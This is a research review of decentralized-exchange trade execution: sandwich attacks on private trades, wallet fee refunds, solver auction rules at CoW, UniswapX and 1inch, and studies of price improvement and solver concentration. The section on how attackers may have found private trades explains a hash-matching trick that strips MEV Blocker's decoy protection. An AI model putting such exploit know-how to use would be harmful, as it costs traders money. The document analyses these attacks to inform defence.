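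Attacks on private trades are also more spread out than attacks in the public mempool, where the attacker's trades usually sit directly on either side of the user's. On Ethereum, the median attack on a private trade had 58 transactions between the front-run and the victim's trade and another 131 before the back-run, and more than 40% of these attacks spread over several blocks. We would expect this if the attacker knows that a trade is coming but can't put it in a bundle, and so has to send both legs separately. Other people then sometimes trade in the same pool before the attacker gets out, which happened in 96.2% of the attacks that lost money and 22.4% of the profitable ones.

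All seven Ethereum bots probably belong to one operator. Six of them ran one after another, each taking over from the last within a week. All seven have similar code, and one address deployed six of them and funded the account that deployed the seventh.

### How the attacker could have found private trades

Heimbach and colleagues found no builder whose blocks contained far more than their proportional share of sandwiches. Builders are the obvious suspects because they read every private transaction they receive, but a builder that leaked trades or attacked them itself should have had a large excess. Titan, the largest builder, had between 1.13 and 1.24 times its proportional share in each month the researchers checked.

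They then searched auction records for the 39,461 trades caught in these attacks, including the unprofitable ones, and found 62.7% in at least one auction's data. Up to February 2025, 70.4% of the trades they could trace had gone through both MEV-Share and MEV Blocker. From August 2025, when their Blink data begin, 86.2% appear in Blink.

When a trade is sent to both MEV-Share and MEV Blocker, a searcher can use MEV-Share's feed to undo MEV Blocker's protection. Every transaction has a hash, a fingerprint that a standard formula computes from its contents. MEV Blocker shows searchers the hashes of both real and fake trades. MEV-Share hides the original hash by applying the formula to it again and publishing the result. But anyone can apply the formula to each hash from MEV Blocker and look for the result in MEV-Share's feed. A match means the trade is real, so the fake trades no longer hide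 it.

This is possible only if somebody sends the same signed transaction to both auctions. Wallets sometimes do so to get it into a block faster or earn a larger refund, and the user may never know. Of the victims, 5,280 appear in only these two auctions, and 88.6% of those were the only victim in their sandwich, so the attacker probably targeted them deliberately. Heimbach and colleagues call the matching plausible but have no direct evidence that the attacker did it.

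No trick of this kind is necessary with Blink, whose approved searchers could read 8,259 of the victims' trades that appear in no other auction's data. About 71% of victims since August 2025 appear in Blink's data, while Blink's *Gas Recoveries* puts the company's share of daily Ethereum transactions at just over 20%. This looks bad for Blink, but the comparison is rough because the 20% includes ordinary payments, and because attackers prefer small tokens, which Blink's customers may trade more than most people do.

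The data don't show where the leaks came from. An approved Blink searcher may be the attacker, or may have passed trades on, but the trades could also have leaked from a wallet or another channel that left no record. Over a third of the victims match no auction, though some may have gone through one that the records missed. When several trades fall between the attacker's two legs, it is impossible to tell which one the attacker was targeting. A burst of victims seen only in MEV Blocker in late 2024 is unexplained. One author works for Flashbots, which runs MEV-Share and supplied the Blink records, so an independent check of the Blink findings would be useful.

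For 62.1% of the victims whose front-run was in the same block, Heimbach and colleagues could rule out any profitable back-run, usually because one of the tokens traded in no other active pool. Only 1.5% had a simple two-pool back-run that would have covered its gas cost, although some of the rest might have had more complicated ones. So wherever the leak was, showing most of these trades to searchers exposed the user with almost no prospect of a refund. Auctions could easily avoid this by withholding from searchers any trade in a token that has no other pool, much as MEV Blocker says it already does.

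### When the network discards a block

Private trades can also become public without anyone leaking them. Sometimes a proposer publishes a block too late and the network discards it. Its transactions go back to waiting for inclusion in a block, but everyone has already had a chance to read them.

Between January 2024 and June 2026, 9,297 discarded blocks exposed 56,730 private swaps. Attackers later sandwiched 2,875 of these swaps, about 5%, in 2,576 attacks. These are in addition to the 30,607. Most of the sandwiched swaps had also appeared in the public mempool before the attack, but 793 had not, so the attackers must have found those in the discarded blocks or through some other source.

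Those 793 trades were much more lucrative to attack. The median attack on a trade that never reached the mempool made $37 after fees. For trades that did reach it, the median was one cent, because competition among bots pushed fees up to 76% of the profit. Heimbach and colleagues could recover only about two-thirds of the discarded blocks they knew of, so the real numbers are probably higher.

### Solana, Tron and Base

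Almost all the money in the study comes from Solana. At first, the evidence there suggested that the validators, who produce the blocks, were involved. Until March 2024, the company Jito, whose software many of them ran, held incoming transactions for up to 200 milliseconds and let searchers read them. Half of the attacks in that period were in blocks produced by validators with more than 1.5 times their fair share of attacks.

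Jito later closed this service, and several organizations withdrew support from suspect validators. By the end of 2025, suspect validators accounted for only 2% of attacks, but there were still about 20,000 attacks a day, 96% of which were now spread over more than one block.

The victims increasingly came from a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up 41.4% of victims in the second quarter of 2025 and never less than 37% after that. Their share of victims was between 13.6 and 20.9 times their share of all swaps. Counting only sandwiches with a single victim roughly halves that ratio. The apps may be leaking trades, but their users also trade small tokens in thin pools, which are more attractive to attack, and the data don't separate the two explanations.

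Since April 2025, 98.5% of the Axiom app's sandwiched transactions have carried a protective flag called jitodontfront, used to tell Jito to reject any bundle that puts another transaction ahead of the user's. The flag works only inside Jito's bundles. Only 16.5% of the sandwiches on flagged Axiom trades included a payment to Jito, so most attackers probably used another route. A user who sees "front-running protection" in an app's settings has little chance of knowing that it covers only Jito's bundles.

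Tron's arrival-order rule fails in a simpler way. Pending transactions are public, so a bot can watch many computers on the network, spot a trade early and get its own purchase to the block producer first. The rule then puts the bot's purchase ahead of the user's trade. Heimbach and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation for the attacks, since they were spread fairly evenly across block producers, but the researchers couldn't directly observe which transactions arrived first.

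Tron claims that its ordering blocks about 98% of front-running. Heimbach and colleagues reply that the bots' success rates range from 74% to 96%. This doesn't really refute the claim, because their count leaves out front-runs that arrive too late to form a sandwich. The bots could arrive too late in most of their attempts and still have these success rates. Even if only 2% of front-running gets through, the 38,567 attacks show that this was enough to support a business for almost two years.

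On Base, one group of attacks coincided with a software fault in August 2023 that exposed pending transactions. Another bot apparently didn't need to see pending transactions. Three wallets were trading similar amounts about every two minutes, over 230 times in total, so the bot could buy before the next trade was due. Private channels and encryption can't prevent this kind of attack as long as past trades are public.

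Arbitrum is set up much like Base, and Monad much like Solana, but neither Arbitrum nor Monad had any persistent attackers. Heimbach and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety, because Solana also ran for years before its first such attack.

### What users do after an attack

*Sandwiched and Silent* followed 36,205 Ethereum users after their first sandwich attack in the public mempool, using data from November 2024 to February 2025. Within 60 days, 37.2% had sent their first private transaction. Among users who had suffered seven attacks, the figure was 54%. About 7.5% of users made no transactions in the 60 days after their first attack. Many of the others were trading again the same day, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the attack.

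The paper interprets the move to private channels as learning. Some of it probably is, but the paper has no comparison group of users who were never attacked. Private transactions rose from 31.8% to 50.1% of all Ethereum transactions in the same four months, so many of these users might have switched anyway, for instance because their wallet changed its default. Those who switched had also lost about as much as those who didn't, which is a little surprising if the loss persuaded them to switch.

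Private channels didn't fully protect users from sandwich attacks. The paper counts 2,932 sandwiches on private trades in November and December 2024, which cost users $409,237 and earned the attackers $293,786. One bot, which the paper tentatively links to jaredfromsubway.eth, carried out about 65% of them. Public trades were sandwiched 117,581 times in the same two months, about 40 times as often.

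The paper calls its private count a lower bound, but one known error would inflate it. The paper treats a trade as private if an archive of the public mempool has no record of it, and Heimbach and colleagues found that the archive had outages, during which public trades would look private. The main attacker, jaredfromsubway, mostly worked in the public mempool, which supports the suspicion that some public trades were counted as private. The two studies disagree about how many private trades attackers hit, but both find that public trades fare far worse.

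### Who gets the refund on fees

Wallets also have reason to like private channels because builders give them part of the user's fee. An Ethereum user pays a base fee, which the network destroys, and a priority fee, which is a tip to the builder for quick inclusion. Builders want a steady supply of transactions, so they return part of the tip to whoever sends them. *Combined refunds*, a post on Flashbots' forum, describes a common arrangement in which wallets and auctions receive a fixed percentage through separate payments. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) put the usual rate at 90% in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*.

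The user who paid the tip often gets none of this back. According to Rosenmayr and Samadi, MetaMask users generally don't receive these refunds. They also find that the average priority fee on MetaMask swaps rose from about $0.15 in early 2024 to $1.20 in 2026, while total spending on priority fees across Ethereum fell.

With a 90% refund, the wallet earns $0.135 on a $0.15 tip and $1.08 on a $1.20 tip, so it makes more money when its users overpay. The wallet also usually suggests the tip, and most users accept the suggestion.

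The larger tip may not buy faster service. A builder who returns 90% of $1.20 keeps $0.12, less than the full $0.15 from the old tip. Vinyas and Janicot argue that such charges make a transaction less attractive to builders and can delay it. In their test, transactions took an average of 1.34 blocks through MEV Blocker, which charges builders for access instead of taking a cut of each tip, and 1.56 through Blink, which takes a cut. This result fits their argument, but it also favors their employer.

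Companies that sell these services openly say that users overpay and that businesses can earn revenue from users' transactions. Many transactions could execute just as fast for a fraction of the fee, according to Flashbots' *Gas Fee Refunds*. Blink tells businesses to expect $0.20 to $0.30 in revenue per Ethereum transaction. bloXroute's *Priority Fee Refund Program* pays refunds only on transactions sent exclusively to bloXroute, so a wallet that wants the refund has to give up other routes into a block.

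None of this proves that any wallet has raised its suggested fees to earn more. Users may be choosing faster settings, or wallets may set high tips because a delayed trade can fail or get a worse price. A better test would compare a wallet's default tip before and after it began receiving refunds. Outsiders can't easily do this, because wallets receive the refunds later, in lump sums that nobody can match to individual transactions. The conflict of interest exists either way, and it is now more direct for MetaMask. Consensys makes the wallet, which suggests the tip, and its division SMG is the new owner of MEV Blocker, an auction that pays refunds to wallets.

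A wallet could remove the conflict by passing the whole refund to the user. Another solution is to let someone who loses money by overpaying set the fee. Rosenmayr and Samadi find that priority fees stay low on 1inch Fusion, CoW Swap and UniswapX, where solvers manage the fee for the user and can combine several orders in one transaction. (Their employer, Greenfield, has invested in the protocol behind CoW Swap.) A solver that overpays has less left to offer the user and is more likely to lose the order to a competitor.

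## How do solvers compete to fill an order?

A solver has a reason to deliver more than the user's limit price only if it might otherwise lose the order to another solver. The auction's rules therefore largely determine how much of the surplus reaches the user.

*Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents* (Canidio and Henneke, 2024) compares the three main systems. In September 2025, CoW Protocol, the system behind CoW Swap, handled $11.2 billion of trades on Ethereum, compared with $1.8 billion for 1inch Fusion and $650 million for UniswapX. An auction typically attracts 10 to 25 solvers. UniswapX and 1inch Fusion auction each order separately, with a price that falls over time. CoW Protocol auctions many orders together and picks the winners by score.

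### A price that falls until someone accepts

The user from the first section is selling 10 ETH. The pool would pay 19,802 USDC, and the user has signed an order that accepts no less than 19,703. Three solvers, A, B and C, look for better routes. After gas, A can deliver at most 19,843 USDC without losing money, B 19,823 and C 19,783.

In a Dutch auction, the amount a solver must deliver starts high and falls until a solver accepts it. Suppose it starts at 19,900 USDC. At 19,843 A would only break even, so A waits. Below 19,823 B can make a profit too. As the security firm OpenZeppelin (2023) points out, a solver who waits for a larger margin may lose the order to one who accepts a smaller one. So A would like to accept just above 19,823, which gives the user about 20 USDC less than A could have paid.

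But A doesn't know B's figure and has to guess how long to wait. A bidder faces the same problem in a sealed first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Chitra and colleagues use the standard formula for that auction:

bid = p − ∫ F(x)^(k−1) dx / F(p)^(k−1)

Here p is the most the solver can deliver, k is the number of solvers, and F(x) is the chance that a given rival can deliver no more than x. The integral runs from the pool's price up to p. Suppose each solver is equally likely to beat the pool by any amount between 0 and 100 USDC. A solver who can beat it by 60 USDC then offers the user 30 USDC more than the pool if there is one rival, and 54 USDC more if there are nine. The formula assumes that the solvers' prices are independent, which is doubtful when they all trade in the same pools.

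The starting price also matters. If the auction started at 19,810, A and B would both accept immediately and the user would get 19,810 from whichever was faster. A very high starting price avoids this, but the auction takes longer and the market may move in the meantime. In an example from 1inch's *Fusion swap resolving*, an order with a market price of about 1.817 million USDC started at 1.92 million and had a minimum of 1.797 million, about 1% below the market. The auction lasted roughly three minutes. 1inch also lets several solvers fill parts of the same order.

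UniswapX adds a round of private bidding before the price starts to fall. Uniswap's *Auction Types* describes the steps on Ethereum:

1. Uniswap Labs, the company behind the app, asks a group of approved market makers for quotes. If the best one beats the pools, the app shows it to the user, who signs an intent with a minimum.
2. The company's server asks the group for final quotes. The highest bidder gets about 24 seconds, or two blocks, to fill the order. In some orders, another solver can still take over by giving the user extra tokens.
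3. If the highest bidder backs out, for example because the market has moved, anyone can fill the order. The price starts at or slightly below the abandoned quote and falls to the user's minimum over about a minute. Then the order expires.

When the highest bidder keeps its promise, the price does not fall, and the user gets the best quote from a limited group. Uniswap Labs approves the group, compares the quotes and adjusts the auction's starting price within the limits the user signed. The user has to trust Uniswap Labs to do this fairly.

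### How CoW Protocol scores and pays solvers

At CoW Protocol, solvers submit complete solutions, and a central service that the CoW DAO team operates picks the winners, according to Pod Network's *CowSwap Solver Auctions*. (Pod Network hopes to replace that service with its own.) CoW Protocol's *What is solving?* defines the score of an order to sell a fixed amount as

score = (surplus + protocol fee) × price of the bought token in a common unit

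In November 2025 CoW introduced a fee of 0.02% of the trade, about 4 USDC here. If A bids everything it can deliver, the protocol takes 4 of the 19,843 USDC and the user gets 19,839, a surplus of 136 over the minimum. A's score is this surplus plus the fee, or 140. By the same calculation, B scores 120 and C scores 80, so A wins.

CoW Protocol's *Solver rewards* gives the formula for what the winner earns:

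reward = total score − reference score − missing score

The total score is the sum of the scores of all winning solutions. The reference score is what the total would have been without this solver's bids, and the missing score is the score of any winning solutions the solver failed to deliver in time. A's reward is therefore 140 − 120 = 20 USDC, which CoW pays in its own token, COW.

This copies a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The next table shows what A would earn from other bids. The last column includes CoW's cap on rewards, which is 2 USDC for this order.

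| A's bid, as a score | User receives | A keeps from the trade | Reward without cap | A's total without cap | A's total with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 19,859 USDC | −20 | 40 | 20 | −18 |
| 140 (honest) | 19,839 USDC | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 122 | 19,821 USDC | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 115 | 19,819 USDC, from B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the cap, A gains nothing by bidding too low, because every dollar it keeps from the trade reduces its reward by a dollar, and a lower bid could lose to B. Bidding too high is also risky. If B had bid 150, A's bid of 160 would have earned a reward of 10 and cost 20 to honor. A's best choice is to bid honestly whatever B does, so A doesn't need to know anything about B. CoW Protocol's *Combinatorial Auctions* explains that the reward is meant to let solvers put all their effort into finding good prices.

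The cap undermines this because, on Ethereum, the reward can't exceed half the protocol fee from the trades that the solver settled. An honest bid then earns A only 2 USDC, while a bid of 122 earns 20. CoW Protocol's *How penalties affect bidding of solvers* acknowledges that shrinking the cap turns a second-price auction into a first-price one. A must again guess B's figure, as in the Dutch auction, and the user loses most of the difference between A's figure and B's.

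CoW's old fixed cap limited the reward in only about 9% of auctions. According to a summary from Alea Research (2025), CoW changed it because it held down rewards on valuable batches and let rewards exceed fees on others. If the 0.02% fee is the only one, the new cap applies whenever the best bid beats the next by more than 0.01% of the order's value. That probably happens in far more than 9% of auctions, so the argument for honest bidding is weaker than when CoW first made it.

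Any part of the solver's half of the fee that isn't paid out as the reward goes into a weekly pool. According to CoW Protocol's *Performance and Consistency Rewards*, coming second earned a solver nothing, which is partly why CoW created the pool. Since June 2026, a solver's share of the pool has depended on how much surplus it offered on certain orders and how reliably it settled the orders it won. This gives solvers some reason to bid high even when the cap applies. In the example, A's 2 USDC reward leaves nothing for the pool.

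If A won with a score of 140 and then failed to settle, its penalty under the formula would be 120, for displacing B. But CoW caps the penalty too, at 0.01% of the order's value for most pairs on Ethereum and never more than $20 per order, so A would owe about $2.

### Adding a second order

Suppose another user wants to spend 20,000 USDC on ETH. The pool would return 9.901 ETH. B makes the best bid for this order alone, at 9.920 ETH. The example leaves out fees from here on to keep the numbers simple.

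A solver who takes both orders can match the two users directly. The seller gets 20,000 USDC, the buyer gets 10 ETH, and neither trade moves the price in a pool. CoW calls this a coincidence of wants. Putting several orders in one transaction also saves gas, even if the users don't want each other's tokens.

But the solver doesn't have to divide the gain equally. It could give the seller 19,800 USDC, buy about 0.1 ETH from the pool with the remaining 200, and give the buyer 10.1 ETH:

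| | Seller receives | Buyer receives | Combined value at 2,000 USDC per ETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best separate bids | 19,843 USDC | 9.920 ETH | 39,683 USDC |
| Match with an even split | 20,000 USDC | 10.000 ETH | 40,000 USDC |
| Match that favors the buyer | 19,800 USDC | 10.100 ETH | 40,000 USDC |

The last two rows have the same score because the score counts only the total. But in the last row, the seller is 43 USDC worse off than with A's separate bid. The seller's limit price doesn't prevent this, because 19,800 is still above the minimum.

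### One price for everyone on the same side

CoW has a rule for dividing gains among users who want the same trade. Everyone who trades the same two tokens in the same direction gets the same price, apart from an adjustment for orders that need extra gas. To enforce this, the protocol gives all such orders in an auction to the same winning solution.

If two users each sell 10 ETH to the example pool separately, the first gets 19,802 USDC and the second gets 19,414. In a batch, the solver sells the 20 ETH together and gives each user 19,608 USDC. The order of their trades doesn't affect what either user receives, so no one can gain by changing it.

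CoW Protocol's *Fair Combinatorial Batch Auction* describes this as protection against MEV bots, but the rule only covers trades inside the batch. When the solver sells the 20 ETH to a public pool, a bot can still sandwich that transaction. The solver has promised the users fixed amounts and normally has to make up any shortfall, so it bears the immediate loss. It will probably bid a little less to allow for that risk.

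Requiring the seller and the buyer to trade at the same price doesn't determine how they split the gains. In the even split, both trade at 2,000 USDC per ETH. In the other match, both trade at about 1,980, and the seller does worse than if their order were filled alone.

### No order should do worse than alone

Until 2025, CoW picked a single winner for each batch by total score and checked afterwards whether every user had received an acceptable price. Angelidakis, Canidio and colleagues (2025), in *Switching to the Fair Combinatorial Auction*, argued that these checks took too much work and gave too much power to whoever ran them. They also noted that a single winner meant throwing away good solutions for unrelated orders. CoW's token holders approved their replacement in May 2025. It works in three steps:

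1. For each pair of tokens and direction, find the best bid that covers only those orders. These bids form the reference outcome.
2. Reject any batch bid that does worse than the reference for any pair and direction it includes.
3. Accept the remaining solution with the highest score, remove all solutions that overlap with it, and repeat until none are left.

In the example, the reference is 19,843 USDC for the seller and 9.920 ETH for the buyer. The bid that favors the buyer fails because the seller would get only 19,800 USDC, and the even split passes. The old auction would have chosen the rejected bid if it had been worth a few dollars more than the even split.

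The rejected bid also doesn't count in the reward calculation. Suppose B proposed the even split, C proposed the other match, and A's separate bid for the buyer was 9.910 ETH. Without B, the best remaining bids would be worth 39,663 USDC, so B's reward before the cap would be 337 USDC. With a 0.02% fee on each order, the cap would reduce it to about 4 USDC. If B doesn't expect another fair match, it would earn much more by offering 19,850 USDC and 9.925 ETH and keeping about 300 USDC. The fairness rule prevents B from making either user worse off, but it doesn't require B to share the gain.

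The theory behind step 2 comes from Canidio and Henneke, who both work for CoW Protocol. They call an auction fair if, for every possible set of bids, each trader receives at least as much as they would have from the single-order bids alone.

Many auctions wouldn't need this rule, because the auctioneer could maximize the total and then compensate anyone who lost out with money. Here the traders want different tokens, and converting one into another costs money. The conversion would be cheap in the example, because ETH and USDC are easy to trade, but CoW handles about 2,000 tokens on Ethereum, many of them hard to trade. Only the solvers know what a conversion would cost them. The auctioneer also doesn't know what each trader would have received alone. If markets were frictionless, it could take that figure from market prices and set it as that trader's limit price. Instead, it has to work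 the figure out from the solvers' bids.

Their model has two traders and two solvers, each a specialist in one of the orders. Suppose that, for either order, the specialist can deliver 100 units and the other solver 80, and that winning both orders lets a solver deliver 10% more on each. Both tokens have the same market value. The auction formats then compare as follows:

- **Separate auctions:** each trader gets at most 80, because the specialist only has to match the weaker solver.
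- **Plain batch auction:** the solvers have to compete for both orders, which raises the total to between 176 and 198. But either trader could end up with less than 80.
- **Fair auction:** each trader gets 88. The weaker solver could offer a trader 88 as part of a batch, so the specialist has to bid 88 on the single order to get that batch rejected.

The fair auction protects each trader but may return less in total than the plain batch auction. This protection also depends on requiring a solver that wins a single order to deliver its own bid. If the solver only has to deliver the second-highest bid, it can't raise the reference by outbidding its rival. Both solvers may then bid zero on single orders, in which case the fairness test guarantees traders nothing.

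These results assume that solvers can't convert one trader's token into the other's during the auction, and that batching improves both orders by the same proportion. If each order had two equally good specialists, separate auctions would already be competitive and could return more than a batch. The model also leaves out protocol rewards, so it doesn't prove that CoW's auction gives the same guarantee. CoW's rule ensures only that no batch can win if it does worse than the best single bids that solvers actually submitted. Solvers can sometimes gain by lowering those bids, though CoW's analysis finds that, ignoring the cap, this is never profitable in batches of two orders or fewer, which made up about 85% of batches at the time.

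CoW Protocol's *Moving from batch auction to the fair combinatorial auction* describes how CoW tested the new rules on 35,000 past auctions. Angelidakis and colleagues expected the change to increase the number of orders filled by about a third and leave the total surplus unchanged. The theory suggests solvers might bid less under the new rules, but the test couldn't show whether they would because it reused old bids.

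### How many solvers are best for the user?

More bidders normally mean better prices, but becoming a solver costs money. Chitra and colleagues model firms that could become solvers, each with its own set-up cost. A firm enters if its expected profit covers that cost, and how many enter depends on how widely solvers' prices vary.

If prices follow an exponential distribution, in which very good prices are rare but have no upper limit, a solver's expected profit falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of solvers that enter. Only solvers with costs below about 1/k enter, which is roughly n/k of the n potential solvers. This number has to equal k, so n/k = k and k is about √n. If prices are instead spread evenly over a fixed range, profit falls as 1/k², and the same reasoning gives the cube root of n. With 100 potential solvers, about 10 enter in the first case and about 5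 in the second.

This assumes that some firms have set-up costs close to zero. If every firm had to spend at least a fixed minimum, the number of solvers would stop growing however many candidates there were. If prices vary so much that their average is infinite, every candidate enters. That may not help the user much, because the winner's price is often so much better than the next best that the winner can keep most of the difference.

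So far, costs reduce the number of solvers, but another solver would still help the user. That can change when solvers raise each other's costs. In the second part of the model, a solver chooses how much effort to put into finding a good price. Each unit of effort gives the solver one random draw of a price between 0 and 1, and the solver uses the best draw. The cost of effort may rise with the number of solvers, for example because they are all trying to buy the same scarce token.

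The next table uses the model's formulas to show the average price the user gets, where 1 is the best possible. It compares a case where the cost of effort is the same for any number of solvers with one where it rises with the square of that number.

| Solvers | No congestion | Heavy congestion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.106 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.006 |

When congestion is heavy, each extra solver discourages the others from searching, which hurts the user more than the added competition helps, so the user does better with two solvers than with ten. Chitra and colleagues find that the threshold is roughly where the cost of effort rises in proportion to the number of solvers. If it rises more slowly, every additional solver benefits the user.

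The result assumes a single order and solvers with identical costs of effort. It also depends heavily on how fast congestion grows, which Chitra and colleagues didn't measure. Strong congestion seems plausible for an obscure token with one small pool, but much less plausible for ETH and USDC. A limit on solvers that helps users in one market could therefore hurt them in another.

Order filling on UniswapX became concentrated among a few solvers. More than 2,000 addresses had filled orders there since 2023, but only 12 did so in January 2024, and the top three handled about 79% of daily volume. This fits the prediction that few firms enter, but is weak evidence for it because solvers needed permission from Uniswap Labs at the time.

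1inch has tried both restricting which solvers can compete and opening access to more of them. In July 2023 its token holders voted to admit only solvers backed by at least 10% of the network's voting power, which allows ten at most. RoundElephant.eth's proposal, *Implement Dynamic Fusion Mode Resolver Whitelist Based on Unicorn Power Threshold*, argued that fewer solvers would reduce gas costs and improve users' rates. By October 2025 the threshold was 5%, and 1inch Network's *Update to Resolver Access Requirements for Fusion Order Flow* called it a barrier to entry that limited competition. Token holders voted to remove it, though solvers still have to pass a background check. Neither proposal gave figures on the prices users had received.

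## Does solver competition get users better prices?

Two research teams have measured how solvers affect users' prices. On large trades between ether and USDC, solvers generally beat the prices in Uniswap's pools by 0.02% to 0.2%. On small trades, they often don't beat them. Both findings depend heavily on which price the researchers use for comparison.

### Better than what?

Price improvement is the relative difference between the price a user got and a benchmark price. Bachu, Wan and Moallemi (2024), in *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions*, write it as

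π = (p − p′) / p′

where p is the price the user got and p′ is the price a typical user could reasonably have got without the auction. They calculate p from the user's balances, as tokens gained divided by tokens given up, and count gas as part of the cost. Gas has to be included because a user pays it separately on an ordinary swap, whereas a solver pays it and recovers it through the price. Gas of $4 is only 0.02% of a $20,000 trade, but it is 2% of a $200 trade.

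Nobody can observe p′, because that trade never happened, so researchers have to pick a substitute. In the previous section's example, solver A won the order to sell 10 ETH and the user received 19,839 USDC. Suppose that a route split across several pools would have returned 19,830, and that the app had quoted 19,850 before the user signed. Leaving out gas, the same trade then has five different scores (a basis point is 0.01%, or $1 on $10,000):

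| Benchmark | Amount | Price improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The user's limit price | 19,703 USDC | +69.0 basis points |
| The single pool | 19,802 USDC | +18.7 |
| A route across several pools | 19,830 USDC | +4.5 |
| The quote the user saw | 19,850 USDC | −5.5 |
| The price on a centralized exchange | 20,000 USDC | −80.5 |

The limit price is the least informative of these benchmarks, because a user can raise the score just by setting a looser limit. The quote helps detect losses that occur while an order waits, but an app could look better by quoting low. Researchers usually use the centralized exchange's midprice, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. Nobody can sell a large amount at the midprice, so trades on a blockchain nearly always look bad against it. The routed trade is the closest to what the user would otherwise have done.

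### Large orders gain more than small ones

Bachu and colleagues used the routed trade as their benchmark. They studied 16,044 swaps between ether and USDC, worth about $386 million, from the Uniswap and 1inch apps in November and December 2023. For each swap, they used Uniswap's public routing program to find the best path through Uniswap's pools, then simulated that trade at the end of the block in which the real one settled.

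Weighted by trade value, Uniswap's users did 4.6 basis points better than the benchmark and 1inch's users 4.3. For trades below $25,000, the results were too noisy to show a reliable gain. On larger trades, the gain settled at about 2 basis points on 1inch and rose to almost 4 on Uniswap for trades of around $200,000. Most of the gain came from solvers' access to more liquidity. Solvers' trades used slightly more gas than ordinary swaps, which cost users 0.5 to 1 basis point.

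These averages cover every swap in each app, including those that no solver filled. Uniswap's app sends an order to solvers only when one of them quotes a better price than the pools, so counting only those orders would have made solvers look better than they are.

Bachu and colleagues ignored any fee that the app itself charges, and a 0.05% fee would erase the average gain. Their simulation can also overstate how well solvers did, because if the real trade used a Uniswap pool, it had already moved the price there before the simulated trade. This probably isn't a serious problem, because ordinary Uniswap swaps scored about zero, as expected, and the apps' gains stayed positive against all eight blocks the researchers tried. Two of the three authors worked for Uniswap Labs.

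Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, added CoW Swap and a second token, PEPE, using data from August 2023 to February 2024. They compared each solver's trade with a swap just before the block in the largest Uniswap v2 pool, and separately with one in the largest v3 pool, where suppliers can concentrate their tokens near the current price. Both comparisons account for gas fees.

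A user would normally choose the better of the two pools. For ether and USDC, that was usually the newer pool, and the typical order did no better or slightly worse through solvers than it would have there, except on CoW Swap. For PEPE, the better pool was the older one, which held $10 million while the newer one shrank from $5 million to $2 million. Solvers barely improved on the older pool for a typical PEPE order. They beat the newer pool by more than 5% on some small trades, but a sensible user would have avoided that pool.

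Solvers did better on large orders. The next table shows results for large trades between ether and USDC against the newer pool, along with how concentrated each venue's solvers were:

| Venue | Largest solvers' share of volume | Price improvement on large orders |
|---|---|---|
| CoW Swap | First 25%, next five about 10% each | Over 20 basis points |
| 1inch Fusion | Top three 80% | About 5 to 10 |
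| UniswapX | Top two over 90% | About 0 to 10 |

Large PEPE orders also got better prices than both pools offered, although 1inch had few of them. 1inch orders below 1 ETH tended to get worse prices than the pools offered. The smallest ether trades got prices more than 10% worse than Binance's midprice, mostly because of gas, while trades near 100 ETH got prices only 0.05% to 0.1% worse.

The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem. A typical order can gain nothing even though the average gain is 4 or 5 basis points, because the average gives more weight to large orders.

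In the table, the venue with the least concentrated solvers had the best prices, which fits the idea that competition helps. But the table covers only three venues, which also differ in other ways. CoW was paying solvers about 16 million of its own tokens a year, so its token holders may have funded part of the improvement. Its orders may also take longer to fill, and Yuminaga and colleagues couldn't measure what the delay costs. They also had no data on orders that solvers declined to fill. Chitra and colleagues expect solvers to help least with extremely illiquid tokens, and neither study covers any such tokens.

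CoW later cited this research as evidence that its prices would still be better after a fee of 2 basis points. The research was weak support for that claim, because the data were well over a year old and a solver that beats one pool can still lose to another app that routes across many.

### When CoW changed what it pays solvers

The fee was part of a reform that took effect on 8 December 2025. According to CoW Protocol's *CIP-74*, the old rules capped a solver's reward at about 0.012 ETH per auction on Ethereum, or 24 USDC at the price in the example. The reform made the cap equal to the protocol's fees from the winning solution. If the 0.02% fee was the only protocol fee, the new cap was 20 cents on a $1,000 order and $200 on a $1 million order, so it fell for orders below about $120,000 and rose for larger ones. A later change halved the new cap.

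Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, tested whether this changed who won orders, using 395 days of public data from March 2025 to March 2026. The main measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all solvers' market shares and would be 1 if a single solver had everything. Zhang fitted an interrupted time series to the daily figures:

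HHI = α + τt + βD + γ(t − t₀)D + ε

Here t is the day, t₀ is the day of the reform, and D is 0 before that day and 1 from that day on. τ is the existing trend, β is any sudden jump, γ is any change in the trend, and ε is noise.

The index rose from an average of 0.176 to 0.241, equivalent to going from 5.7 equal-sized solvers to 4.1. The top solver's share of volume rose from 29.6% to 39.5%. After allowing for the trend, the index jumped by 0.055 and the top share by 8.2 percentage points. About 22 solvers were active both before and after, so the change came from volume shifting between solvers, not from solvers leaving.

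The timing suggests that the reform caused the rise in concentration at CoW. Zhang searched the series for its largest break without specifying a date and found it on 12 December. UniswapX, which had no such reform, also became more concentrated, but its break came on 31 December and involved a different firm. A market-wide cause is therefore unlikely, though something else could have happened at CoW in the week of the reform.

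One solver, Rizzolver, carries most of the aggregate change. Without it, the jump in the index shrinks from 0.055 to 0.004, and the jump in the top share becomes a fall of 0.022. Rizzolver may have grown because of the reform, or it may simply have improved its software that month. Zhang therefore relies more on the pattern by order size:

| Order value | Jump in HHI | Without Rizzolver |
|---|---|---|
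| Under $1,000 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | −0.052 | −0.055 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | +0.025 | 0.000 |
| Over $100,000 | +0.085 | +0.036 |

Large orders became more concentrated and small ones more dispersed, roughly as expected from the change in the cap. Zhang reports a perfect rank correlation with a p-value of 0.042, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The test ranks only four groups, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so its lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

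The mix of orders changed too. CoW Protocol's *CIP-74 Retrospective* reports that volume fell by more than expected after the fee took effect. Rizzolver's large trades dropped from 191 to 100 a day, but its share rose because its rivals lost a larger fraction of theirs. Some of that shift could have come from which customers left rather than from changes in how solvers bid.

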